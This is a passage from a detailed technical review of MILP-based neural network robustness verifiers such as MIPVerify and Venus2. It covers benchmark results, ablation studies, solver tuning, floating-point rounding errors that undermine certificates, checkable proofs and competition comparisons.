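| Eran | 76 | 25 / 24 | 25 / 3 | 18 / 0 | 165 | 896.1 |
| VeriNet | – | 25 / 22 | 20 / 15 | 16 / 8 | 44 of 150 | 597.2 |

The paper lists 22 decided queries for Eran on the four-layer network at ε = 0.05, but this report uses 3 because the paper's total for Eran and Eran's mean time of 1,688 seconds on that set both suggest 3. The "Undecided" column is based on sums of the separate results, which differ from the paper's totals by between 2 and 10 queries for Venus, MIPVerify, Marabou and VeriNet. These discrepancies don't affect which tool came first. Most of the undecided queries are presumably timeouts, though the paper does not separate them from other failures.

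Only Venus2 decided every query. The other tools left queries undecided mainly on the two deeper MNIST networks at ε = 0.05, where VeriNet, the best of them, decided 23 of 50. On the two-layer network, Venus2 was barely faster than MIPVerify, averaging 2.8 seconds against 2.9 at the larger radius. Venus2 apparently started splitting on only 2 of those 25 queries, compared with 23 on the four-layer network and 24 on the six-layer one.

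Some tools were faster than Venus2 on easy queries. Nnenum, which propagates geometric sets through the network and splits ReLUs as it goes, averaged 1.8 seconds on ACAS Xu, against 11.3 for Venus2. Nnenum and VeriNet each decided more MNIST queries than Venus2 within 100 seconds per query. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 takes to build its graphs and programs.

### What the 145% measures

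The abstract reports "145% performance gains over the present state-of-the-art in complete verification". This figure compares Venus2 only with Nnenum, the second-best tool, and it compares mean times over all 336 queries:

237.0 / 96.6 = 2.45.

Nnenum took 2.45 times as long as Venus2, or 145% longer, which means Venus2 took 59% less time. Averaging the separate results instead gives 220 seconds for Nnenum and 89 for Venus2, which is almost the same ratio. By the first calculation, the 2020 version of Venus took 289% longer than Venus2, and MIPVerify took about 500% longer.

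Venus2 decided 336 queries, 15% more than Nnenum's 293, so the 145% does not mean that it decided more than twice as many. The paper reports 13%, which is the share of all queries that Nnenum left undecided.

The mean depends mostly on the two deeper networks at ε = 0.05, whose 50 queries account for 86% of Nnenum's total time and 82% of Venus2's. Nnenum failed on 38 of these, and the time limit determines how much each failure adds to its mean. A longer limit would probably have raised the 145% figure, and a much shorter one would have lowered it. At the 2021 competition, with limits of two to five minutes, Venus2 decided only 47 of 90 queries on the same three MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05.

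The way the settings were chosen is another reason for caution. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose the depth and the node threshold separately for each network. They found that Venus2 is fastest at intermediate values of both, using networks and radii that also appear in the main comparison.

### How much the choice of neuron contributes

An ablation study at ε = 0.05 changes one part of Venus2 at a time. Each cell gives the number of queries decided out of 25, with the mean time in brackets. The last row repeats the 2020 tool's results from the main comparison.

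| Version | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Venus2 | 25 (2.8 s) | 25 (383 s) | 25 (606 s) |
| New graph for every split | 25 (6.6 s) | 24 (472 s) | 17 (1,097 s) |
| Random choice of neuron | 25 (4.3 s) | 23 (712 s) | 18 (1,105 s) |
| One thread | 25 (6.0 s) | 24 (501 s) | 21 (1,154 s) |
| Venus (2020) | 25 (5.5 s) | 3 (1,603 s) | 3 (1,595 s) |

Choosing neurons by their dependencies helps. On the six-layer network, the verifier decides seven more queries this way than with random choice, in little more than half the time. Reusing each graph for several splits matters about as much on this network, since the version that builds a new graph for every split does no better than random choice.

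However, most of the improvement over the 2020 tool must come from something else. Even when it chose the neurons to split at random, Venus2 decided 41 of the 50 queries on the deeper networks, against 6 for Venus. Parallel solving does not explain this either, because Venus2 decided 45 on a single thread. Better bounds may be part of the answer. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, the tool adjusts the linear relaxation of each ReLU to reduce the error in later layers. The ablation study does not test this separately, and the paper does not state whether the random version still fixes the neurons that depend on the one it splits. If it does, dependencies contribute more than the comparison shows.

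### Search outside the solver

In the 2020 design, one Gurobi run handles each subproblem from input splitting, and Gurobi can reuse all the information it gathers during that run. This includes the best solution so far, globally valid cuts, and a record of which splits have raised the bound most. Venus2 divides the search among separate runs, each of which must collect this information again. Venus2 also abandons the first run, which may have explored thousands of nodes before the splitting starts.

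Losing the incumbent has little effect on a robustness query, because each run only compares its subproblem with a fixed threshold. Losing the cuts and the record of useful splits could have a larger effect, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio did not measure it.

In return, Venus2 can use information that Gurobi does not have. The callback in the 2020 tool recomputes bounds inside a branch, but only to look for dependencies, so the big-M constants in the program are never tightened. A separate program for each subproblem can have tighter constants as well as fewer 0/1 variables. Using separate programs also avoids the uncertainty over whether Gurobi will use a cut. The results on the deeper networks suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile for hard queries, and the node threshold avoids the extra work on easy ones.

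The 2021 competition entry combined the two designs and ran on the Venus2 code. SAIL, the Imperial College London laboratory that develops the tool, now lists a single program called Venus on its download page, *Software*, and refers readers to both papers for its method.

Later versions of Venus build on the 2021 method and do more before calling Gurobi. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues describe one version in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023). It splits a ReLU and then tries to prove the property in each branch from symbolic bounds alone. Gurobi receives only the branches that remain open when the search tree reaches a set limit. They rebuilt the tool, which had supported only fully connected networks, to analyse a Boeing network that locates runway markings in camera images. The network has 75 layers and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements.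 With three hours per query, Venus proved robustness for all 20 test images when each pixel could change by 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻³, it found counterexamples for 8 images and timed out on the other 12.

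## Solver choice, solver settings and rounding errors

The choice of solver and its settings can affect how many queries a verifier decides within the time limit. The solver also computes with rounded numbers, so some of its answers may be wrong.

### One network, three solvers

Tjeng and colleagues repeated their test of the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1 with two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK.

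| Solver | Lower bound on adversarial error | Upper bound | Undecided images | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 0 | 3.52 |
| Cbc | 4.30% | 4.82% | 52 | 18.92 |
| GLPK | 3.50% | 7.30% | 380 | 35.78 |

With Cbc, MIPVerify still gives better bounds than the two fast methods that need no solver, the PGD attack (4.11%) and Wong and Kolter's bound (5.82%). With GLPK, both of its bounds are worse.

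GLPK failed at a higher rate on images with counterexamples than on robust images. If Gurobi's results are correct, 249 correctly classified images have a counterexample, and GLPK missed 88 of them (35%). It failed to prove robustness for 292 of the 9,562 robust images (3%). The relaxation alone is probably enough to prove robustness for most robust images on this network, whereas a counterexample requires a solution in which every 0/1 variable is a whole number.

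GLPK's mean time is probably too low. If each of the 380 undecided images had used the full 1,200 seconds, they alone would have added 46 seconds to the average. Either the limit was shorter in this test or the average leaves out part of that time. The solvers date from 2018 or earlier, and the network is one of the easiest in the paper, so the differences between solvers could be larger or smaller today.

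### Tuning the solver automatically

Both MIPVerify and Venus use Gurobi with its default settings. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), describes an attempt to find better settings. König and two co-authors published preliminary results for MIPVerify in 2021 and the full study in 2022. They selected 62 settings that affect Gurobi's speed, such as the rule for choosing the next step when solving a linear program.

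A program called SMAC searches for good solver settings. It runs the solver with various combinations of settings, fits a statistical model that predicts the running time, and uses the model to choose the next combination to try. No combination worked well on all queries. The same combination could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query and time out on another that the default solved.

König therefore used a second program, Hydra, to build a portfolio of up to four combinations. In each round, Hydra searches for the combination that would most improve the existing portfolio. It credits a candidate for queries where it beats the portfolio, without penalizing it where it is slower. The finished portfolio runs all its combinations in parallel, one per core, and stops when one finds an answer. The search took 192 hours for each benchmark, plus time for validation.

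The table compares default and tuned settings on ACAS Xu, MLP_A and the MNIST network from the 2020 Venus tests. MLP_A is the 500-neuron network on which MIPVerify timed out most often. CPU time is the average over queries that at least one version solved.

| Tool and network | CPU time, default / tuned (s) | Timeouts, default / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MLP_A | 39,772 / 8,478 | 21.29% / 14.96% |
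| MIPVerify, Venus's MNIST network | 2,969 / 1,844 | 1.57% / 1.38% |
| Venus, MLP_A | 6,534 / 636 | 9.76% / 6.10% |
| Venus, Venus's MNIST network | 1,975 / 272 | 1.63% / 0.58% |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1,314 / 443 | one fewer timeout |

The averages count each timeout as ten times the time limit, which was 38,400 CPU seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus, so the speed-ups largely reflect the number of timeouts. On MLP_A, the default version of MIPVerify timed out on 694 images that the portfolio solved, and the penalty for these timeouts makes up at least three quarters of the default version's average.

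The speed-up of 4.7 in the first row also depends on the baseline. The default version ran on 32 cores for 20 minutes per image, and Gurobi uses many cores inefficiently on these queries. With the same CPU time on a single core, the default settings left 17.66% of the images undecided and averaged 20,117 seconds. The portfolio was 2.4 times as fast as this single-core run, and more than half of the reduction in timeouts came from using fewer cores for longer.

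Tuning Venus also changed which cuts it used. By default, Venus used its dependency and ideal cuts and switched off some of Gurobi's. König switched off Venus's cuts so that SMAC could adjust all of Gurobi's. The 7-fold and 10-fold gains on the two MNIST networks may therefore come partly from the different cuts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the tuned settings.

MIPVerify is missing from the ACAS Xu row because it timed out on more than 80% of those queries with the default settings, which left SMAC with almost no differences in running time to learn from.

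### What the solver accepts as zero

Gurobi calculates in double-precision floating point, which stores about 16 significant digits. Rounding can make a correct solution appear to violate a constraint slightly, so the solver has to tolerate small violations. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default feasibility tolerance lets a solution violate any constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. The default integrality tolerance lets a 0/1 variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵.

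The second tolerance matters most for the big-M encoding. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of −3, so its true output is 0, and the encoding uses M = 1,000,000. The constraint that should switch the neuron off is

y ≤ 1,000,000·a.

If the solver sets a = 0.00001, it accepts the value as 0, but the constraint then allows an output of 10. The encoding's other upper limit is close to a million, so it doesn't prevent this. If the pre-activation is known never to exceed 5, the constraint becomes y ≤ 5·a and the output can be at most 0.00005.

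Individual bounds therefore make a verifier more accurate as well as faster. Tools that use one large constant for the whole network are more exposed to this error, which Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls a trickle flow. The IntegralityFocus setting is meant to reduce it. Users can also tighten the integrality tolerance, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* gives a minimum of 10⁻⁹ and warns that very tight values may make solving much slower. With M = 1,000,000, even the minimum allows an output of 0.001 where it should be 0. A third option is an indicator constraint, which states directly that y = 0 when a = 0. It needs no M but often takes longer to solve.

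This kind of leak adds behaviour that the network doesn't have, so it can produce a false counterexample. Running the network on the image exposes the error but leaves the query unresolved, because the solver stopped before finishing its search. In a minimum-distortion query, a false counterexample can also become the incumbent and lead the solver to discard branches that contain real counterexamples.

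### When the solver wrongly finds nothing

The opposite error, falsely reporting that a problem has no solution, is worse for a verifier, because the verifier treats "no solution" as a proof of robustness. AIMMS's *Feasibility*, a manual page for software that calls Gurobi, warns that tightening the feasibility tolerance too far can cause this error.

Badly scaled numbers can have the same effect. Gurobi's manual gives the example of a linear program whose optimum is about −4,497. Changing the units of its variables should not change the optimum. The solver still finds it when the units are changed by random factors of up to 1,000, but reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded" when the factors go up to 10⁸. The manual recommends keeping all coefficients within a range of about six orders of magnitude. Most trained networks probably come close to this, but a constraint that combines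 a large M with a very small weight may not.

The solver's answers are also unreliable for queries close to the threshold. In the two-input example from the first section, the minimum of o is exactly 0, so o cannot be at most −10⁻⁷. But the point where o = 0 misses that requirement by only 10⁻⁷, which is within the tolerance, so the solver may accept it as a solution. It may also report that no solution exists, because it does not search specifically for nearly feasible points. The manual describes both answers as legitimate for such problems and notes that switching the solver's simplification step on or off can change the answer.

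Lomuscio and Maganti recognised in 2017 that rounding could make an unsafe network appear safe. Their encoding gives each neuron a tolerance term e ≥ 0 and relaxes the two constraints that link its output y to its pre-activation x:

y ≥ x − e and y ≤ x + M·δ + e,

where δ is 1 for an inactive neuron. The solver minimises the sum of these terms, which may not exceed 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs.

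The terms enlarge the set of runs that the program allows, so the verifier errs towards reporting that a forbidden output is reachable. Users can check such a report by running the network. However, the terms don't guarantee that a proof is correct, because the limit of 10⁻⁶ applies to the whole network, and rounding a single pre-activation near 100 to 32 bits can cause an error of almost 4·10⁻⁶. The solver also still rounds its own calculations and can discard a branch by mistake.

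### Certificates that turned out to be wrong

Two studies showed that these errors can affect verdicts. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network with the method of Xiao and colleagues. They found images that MIPVerify had certified as robust but that the running network misclassified after a change within the certified radius.

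Jia and Rinard ran each network with five standard methods for computing convolutions, on CPUs and GPUs. With 32 images per network, there were 320 combinations of image and method, and the certificate was wrong for 82 of them. Wrong certificates ranged from 8 of 64 for one method to 32 of 64 for a fast method that rounds less accurately. The same certificate can therefore be right on one device and wrong on another. They searched deliberately for such cases, so these figures do not measure how often certificates are wrong for ordinary test images.

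In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied networks designed to mislead MIPVerify. They found that the robustness it reports can differ radically from the network's actual robustness, not only in borderline cases. This happened with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, so switching between them would not have helped. The result matters most when whoever submits a network for certification has a reason to cheat.

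Zombori and colleagues also point out that verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, while the network in use rounds after every operation, so its output can depend on the order of addition. For example, in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A certificate can be wrong because the solver's result is wrong for the ideal network, or because the real network behaves differently from the ideal one.

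This second problem also affects tools that don't use MILP. *No Soundness in the Real World* tested several well-known verification methods and found that networks designed for a particular device or order of operations could make all of them give wrong results. On ordinary networks, an incomplete verifier has some protection because its bounds are loose. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the MNIST images that Jia and Rinard used to challenge MIPVerify's certificates.

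### Safety margins, exact solvers and whole-number networks

The easiest remedy is a safety margin. A user could verify a network at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999, or require the correct label's score to exceed every other score by a minimum amount. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because the error may be much larger than the margin on some networks. Zombori and colleagues suggest making a very small random change to the weights before verification. This barely affects an ordinary network's output and defeats their own attack, but they expect that other attacks would still work.

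An exact solver would remove the solver's rounding errors, but in 2020 Jia and Rinard saw three obstacles: exact solving would probably be too slow, the verifier would also have to compute its constants l and u exactly, and the proof would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic. They considered a conservative solver more practical. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its bounds stay valid but may be slightly loose. To cover the network's own rounding errors as well, the verifier has to account for how the network computes its sums, and switching to a faster convolution method or a less precise number format would invalidate the proof.

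Exact solvers have since become easier to use. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs, which uses no tolerances. To save time, it replaces many exact calculations with floating-point ones that round in the safe direction. It also writes a file recording how it derived its bounds, so another program can check them. This addresses part of the first obstacle, although neural networks may still produce programs too large for the exact mode. The other two obstacles concern the verifier and the network rather than the solver.

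Quantisation avoids the mismatch by changing the network. If all neuron outputs and weights are multiples of 0.01, every product of an output and a weight, and every sum of such products, is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any device. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the bit-level behaviour of networks for processors that have only integer arithmetic. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, treat the extreme case, in which each neuron has only two possible values. A developer has to train and deploy a quantised network to use this method, so it does not help with an unquantised network already in use.

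### Proofs that another program can check

A user who does not want to trust the solver can request a proof and check it with a much simpler program. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point records which neuron the verifier split, and each leaf contains a list of numbers showing that its linear constraints contradict each other.

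The two-input example shows what such a list does. To prove that o = r1 − r2 cannot be −0.1 or less, the tree needs only the split on the second neuron. In the branch where that neuron is on, the constraints include

- r1 ≥ h1
- r2 ≤ h2
- h1 − h2 = 2·x1
- x1 ≥ 0
- r1 − r2 ≤ −0.1 (the violation being tested)

The first three constraints give r1 − r2 ≥ 2·x1, and adding twice the fourth gives r1 − r2 ≥ 0. Combining this with the last gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1. The leaf therefore only has to store the multipliers 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. In the other branch, r1 ≥ 0 and r2 ≤ 0 already contradict the last constraint. If the multipliers are fractions or whole numbers, a checker can add up the constraints without rounding, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers or how large its tolerances were.

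Two papers from December 2025 apply this idea to ReLU networks, using exact fractions as multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* uses them so that users don't have to trust the solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* shows that the time to check one leaf grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. It supports its claims with a worked example rather than measurements on large networks.

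Checking one leaf takes little compute, but there may be very many. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and that storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. With a commercial MILP solver, the proof would also have to justify every cut and simplification.

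Most practical work on such proofs has so far used Marabou, which combines linear programming with case splits but doesn't rely on a MILP solver's search. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's first proof checker also used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that a later checker was itself proved correct. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with a logic solver and write proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases, but they write that only a handful of verifiers produce any proofs.

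Even a checked proof of this kind applies only to a network that computes with exact numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds that guarantees derived for exact numbers can fail when the network runs in floating point, especially in 16-bit formats.

Verifying the network's program code, with every rounding step, would close this gap but takes a lot of time and memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried general software verifiers on 912 tasks. One, ESBMC, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones in its basic configuration, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, gave more than twice as many correct verdicts but also up to 121 wrong ones. Continental (2026) has announced a verifier whose bounds hold for any order of floating-point operations, and says a publication will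 follow.

### What "exact" means for a published result

The exact adversarial error of 4.38% comes from 438 images that count as errors. Anyone with the network and the stored counterexamples can check these errors by running the network, regardless of which solver found the counterexamples. A counterexample that only produces a tie between classes may fail this check on some devices.

The proofs for the other 9,562 images can't be checked in this way. They depend on Gurobi's search, on the floating-point bounds that MIPVerify computed beforehand, and on the assumption that the running network behaves like the ideal one. If some of these proofs are wrong, the true error is higher than 4.38%. The lower bound on adversarial error is therefore much better supported than the upper bound, even when the two are equal.

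Cbc's range (4.30% to 4.82%) and GLPK's (3.50% to 7.30%) both contain Gurobi's result, so the totals are consistent. This is a limited check, because all three runs used MIPVerify's encoding, and Zombori and colleagues showed that different solvers can make the same mistake.

For an ordinary network and test image, a rounding error changes the verifier's answer only if the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by a very small margin or the mixed-integer program is badly scaled. Such cases are probably rare in the published results, but a robustness query does not reveal them, because the solver reports only that it found no counterexample, not how close any other label's score came to the correct label's.

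## The tools in competitions and independent comparisons

Each tool's developers chose the networks, perturbation radii, computers and time limits for their own tests, and their tool usually performed best. Comparisons are more reliable when someone else runs several tools on the same queries. MIPVerify and Venus have been included in a few such comparisons, but NSVerify and Sherlock in hardly any.

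### Who entered the competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (slides by Bak, 2020) lists 18 tools whose teams intended to enter the first edition, including Sherlock, MIPVerify and Venus. Only eight teams took part. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), MIPVerify entered only in 2020, and Venus entered in 2020 and 2021. NSVerify and Sherlock entered none of the first three editions.

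The first edition had no ranking, and each team ran its tool on its own hardware. SAIL (2020), the laboratory behind Venus, wrote that Venus and VeriNet, its other verifier, were among the best tools on several benchmarks. nnenum's developers wrote that it was the only tool to verify all the ACAS Xu queries, each in under 10 seconds. But the teams' machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable.

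SAIL supplied three fully connected MNIST networks for the 2020 competition. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later tested Venus2 on them, and the 2021 competition used them again.

### The 2021 results on MNIST and ACAS Xu

In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Teams chose between a machine with 48 virtual CPUs and one with a GPU and 8 virtual CPUs, at about the same price. They could also tune their tools for each benchmark beforehand. Venus2, the version that splits on dependencies, ran on CPUs.

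The MNIST benchmark had 90 queries, which tested 15 correctly classified images on each of the three networks at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05. The time limit was two minutes for the two-layer network and five minutes for the other two. ACAS Xu had 186 queries, with a limit of just under two minutes. The table, based on the results in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, lists the eight tools with the highest MNIST scores.

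| Tool | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples | MNIST: undecided of 90 | ACAS Xu: undecided of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 49 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 39 | 21 | 30 | 1 |
| Debona | 37 | 22 | 31 | 60 |
| OVAL | 37 | 21 | 32 | 1 |
| ERAN | 34 | 22 | 34 | 15 |
| Marabou | 35 | 19 | 36 | 3 |
| Venus2 | 31 | 16 | 43 | 2 |
| nnenum | 35 | 12 | 43 | 1 |

The published totals combine the three MNIST networks and both radii, and do not separate timeouts from other failures.

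On ACAS Xu, Venus2 was close to the best. It decided one query fewer than α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, but scored slightly higher because it was more often among the fastest tools. On MNIST it completed 18 fewer proofs than α,β-CROWN and missed at least six counterexamples that other tools found. It may have missed them because it lacked gradient-based attacks, which the organisers' report describes in VeriNet, ERAN and OVAL but not in Venus. Tjeng and colleagues had recommended running such attacks before the solver.

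On these networks, VeriNet decided 60 of the 90 competition queries and Venus2 decided 47. The order was the reverse in the Venus2 paper, where Venus2 decided all 150 queries and VeriNet 106. The competition's shorter time limit probably explains much of the reversal, since the paper allowed 30 minutes per query and VeriNet was ahead there on queries that took less than 100 seconds. VeriNet had also gained a new splitting method in the meantime. A user who can wait half an hour for each answer might still prefer Venus2.

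Marabou improved even more, from deciding 59 of 150 queries in the Venus2 paper to 54 of 90 in the competition, with much less time per query. Its competition entry first computed tighter bounds, then used some CPUs to solve a MILP encoding with Gurobi and the rest to run a new search method. The competition machine also had far more CPUs than the desktop in the paper, so the results do not show how much Gurobi contributed.

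Venus2 finished seventh of twelve overall, with 189 points against 780 for α,β-CROWN. This gap exaggerates the difference between the tools, because Venus2 entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, and received no points for the other five. On the three that Venus2 entered, α,β-CROWN scored 291.

The third was a set of networks that look up positions in a database. Venus2 decided 35 of these queries and α,β-CROWN decided 75. Venus2 also lost 100 points for one answer that contradicted the other tools' answers. The organisers did not yet require counterexamples as evidence, so they treated an answer as wrong if it differed from every other tool's, though they acknowledge that it may sometimes be right.

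### CIFAR-10 without the MILP tools

Venus2 entered none of the 2021 CIFAR-10 benchmarks, which all used convolutional or residual networks, and MIPVerify did not compete that year. The competition therefore gives no fair count of the CIFAR-10 queries either tool could solve, but the top-ranked tools' results still indicate how difficult those queries were.

One benchmark had two adversarially trained residual networks, one with 6,244 ReLUs, tested at ε = 2/255, and one with 14,436, tested at ε = 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had left out images on which a PGD attack succeeded. With five minutes per image, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 58 of the remaining 72 images, VeriNet for 48 and ERAN for 43.

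Another benchmark, from the OVAL team, allows a rough comparison with MIPVerify. One of its three networks has two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 6,244 ReLUs, and its designers trained it with Wong and Kolter's method for ε = 2/255. All of this matches the CIFAR-10 version of CNN_A, on which MIPVerify left only 36 of 10,000 images undecided at that radius. In the competition, the best tools decided 14 of the benchmark's 30 queries within the limit of 12 minutes per query.

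The OVAL team had deliberately made its queries hard. For each image, it searched for the radius at which a simple relaxation stops proving robustness and the radius at which an attack starts to succeed, then chose a value between the two. Fast methods fail in this range, so a complete verifier has to search. MIPVerify's test used one radius for every image, and most of those images were easy. The difference between the success rates, 99.6% on MIPVerify's test and 47% on OVAL's, is therefore due more to the choice of queries than to the tools.

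The CIFAR-10 queries from the first competition soon became too easy to separate the best tools. In 2021, the organisers kept two convolutional networks from 2020 and added a larger one as an unscored benchmark. α,β-CROWN decided 190 of these queries and OVAL decided 187. According to Brix and colleagues, only a few remained unsolved by 2022.

### MIPVerify, Venus and Neurify on the same four networks

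Zhu, Wang and colleagues make the most direct comparison of MIPVerify and Venus in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their tool, Agrify, is also built on Gurobi. It first runs a PGD attack to find a counterexample, then uses the distance to that counterexample to limit the range of each pixel. A MIPVerify user has to guess this limit in a minimum-distortion query. Agrify then computes each neuron's bounds with symbolic intervals, as Venus does.

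The comparison used the first 100 MNIST test images at a radius of 15/255, or about 0.059, with all four tools run on a 32-core workstation. The time limits were one hour per image and 24 hours per network. The last network in the table is MLP_A, on which MIPVerify had many timeouts.

| Hidden layers | Agrify (s) | MIPVerify (s) | Venus (s) | Neurify (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24 | 203 | 1,452 | 50 | 799 |
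| 40, 20 | 566 | 2,262 | 67 | out of time |
| 512, 512 | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 | out of memory |
| 500 (MLP_A) | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 | out of time |

Zhu and colleagues' table shows that Venus was the fastest on the first three networks and Agrify on the fourth, but they write that Agrify was superior on all four. They also report a speed-up of up to 69 times in their abstract, but the largest ratio between finished runs in the table is less than 36.

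MIPVerify took 14 to 34 times as long as Venus on the first three networks, but the two tools were solving different problems. MIPVerify and Agrify looked for the closest counterexample, while Venus could stop at any counterexample within the radius. On these networks, between 83 and 96 of the images had one, so Venus could often stop early where MIPVerify had to keep searching. On MLP_A, 94 of the 98 correctly classified images were robust, so for most images both tools had to prove that no counterexample existed, and they took nearly the same time.

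The results on the 512-neuron layers therefore do not provide the comparison missing from the Venus paper, which used that network but did not run MIPVerify. A fair test would give both tools the feasibility query. On MLP_A, where the two questions are nearly the same, MIPVerify decided every image and Venus left four undecided, which may account for up to four of Venus's ten hours.

Zhu and colleagues checked Venus's counterexamples and found that some did not fool the network. They attribute this to floating-point precision in Venus's code but do not say how many failed. By default, Agrify considers only the rival label with the second-highest score, so its proofs do not rule out misclassification as one of the other eight. Its totals nevertheless agree with MIPVerify's on all four networks.

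The order in which a verifier checks rival labels can also affect its speed. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) tested this on 100 MNIST images and small fully connected networks, using an extension of MIPVerify that sorts the labels before checking them. In one test at the smallest radius, the total time fell from 3,803 to 2,741 seconds, and the verification results were the same.

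### A larger study without either tool

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) made the broadest independent comparison in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They collected 79 networks from the research literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and ran eight complete verifiers on them. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year. VNN-COMP lets developers tune their entries, but this study used default settings to show what a user would experience without the developers' help.

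Neither MIPVerify nor Venus was among the eight tools compared. Most of the CPU tools ran through DNNV, a program that translates a network and a property into the format each verifier needs, and DNNV did not support robustness queries for MIPVerify. Venus was not among the methods reviewed for the comparison. It would have qualified by placing in the top five in the 2021 or 2022 competition, but it had finished seventh.

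The study still provides evidence on whether one verifier is best for everything. The table shows how many of 2,500 queries on ReLU networks each tool decided at ε = 0.012, with a one-hour limit per query. BaDNB belongs to the OVAL framework, β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, and MN-BaB is the successor to ERAN.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
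| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

A different tool led in each of the four groups. The ranking also changed with the radius. On MNIST, most CPU tools decided far more queries than Marabou at small radii, but at large radii Marabou matched some of them and beat others.

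König and colleagues conclude that the verifiers complement each other and that users should run several in parallel, but the gains they measured were modest. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together decided 1,817 queries, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with the same total CPU time. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together decided 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

Many of the differences come from software compatibility rather than the methods. Each CPU tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries because of unsupported network structures or undefined errors. BaDNB failed for the same reasons on more than half of the MNIST queries (1,312). Whether a tool supports a given network may matter more to a user than how well it searches.

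GPUs cost more to rent than CPUs, so König and colleagues also compared the tools at equal cost by dividing the GPU time limit by about 47. The GPU tools were still the most economical choice in many cases.

### Venus2 against newer verifiers

More recently, a competing team, Zhou and colleagues, tested Venus2 with a limit of 200 seconds per query. Their own method derives cuts from branches a verifier has already finished. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time for two small, adversarially trained convolutional networks.

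| Verifier | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Venus2 | 35.5% (148 s) | 47.5% (26 s) |
| β-CROWN | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 45.5% (5.2 s) |
| β-CROWN with cuts from a MILP solver | 70.5% (7.3 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) |
| The method of Zhou and colleagues | 75.5% (13.4 s) | 49.0% (4.3 s) |
| Highest possible share | 76.5% | 50.0% |

On the MNIST network, Venus2 proved less than half as many images robust as the best method. On the CIFAR-10 network, it proved more images robust than β-CROWN did, though it took five times as long, and it came within 2.5 percentage points of the highest possible share. The solver-based approach can therefore work on convolutional networks, at least when the radius is small. The comparison has no result for Venus2 on a larger CIFAR-10 network, because the tool either did not support the network or stopped with an error. The best method proved only 54.5%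 of the images robust on that network, where the highest possible share was 65%.

### From general solvers to specialised verifiers

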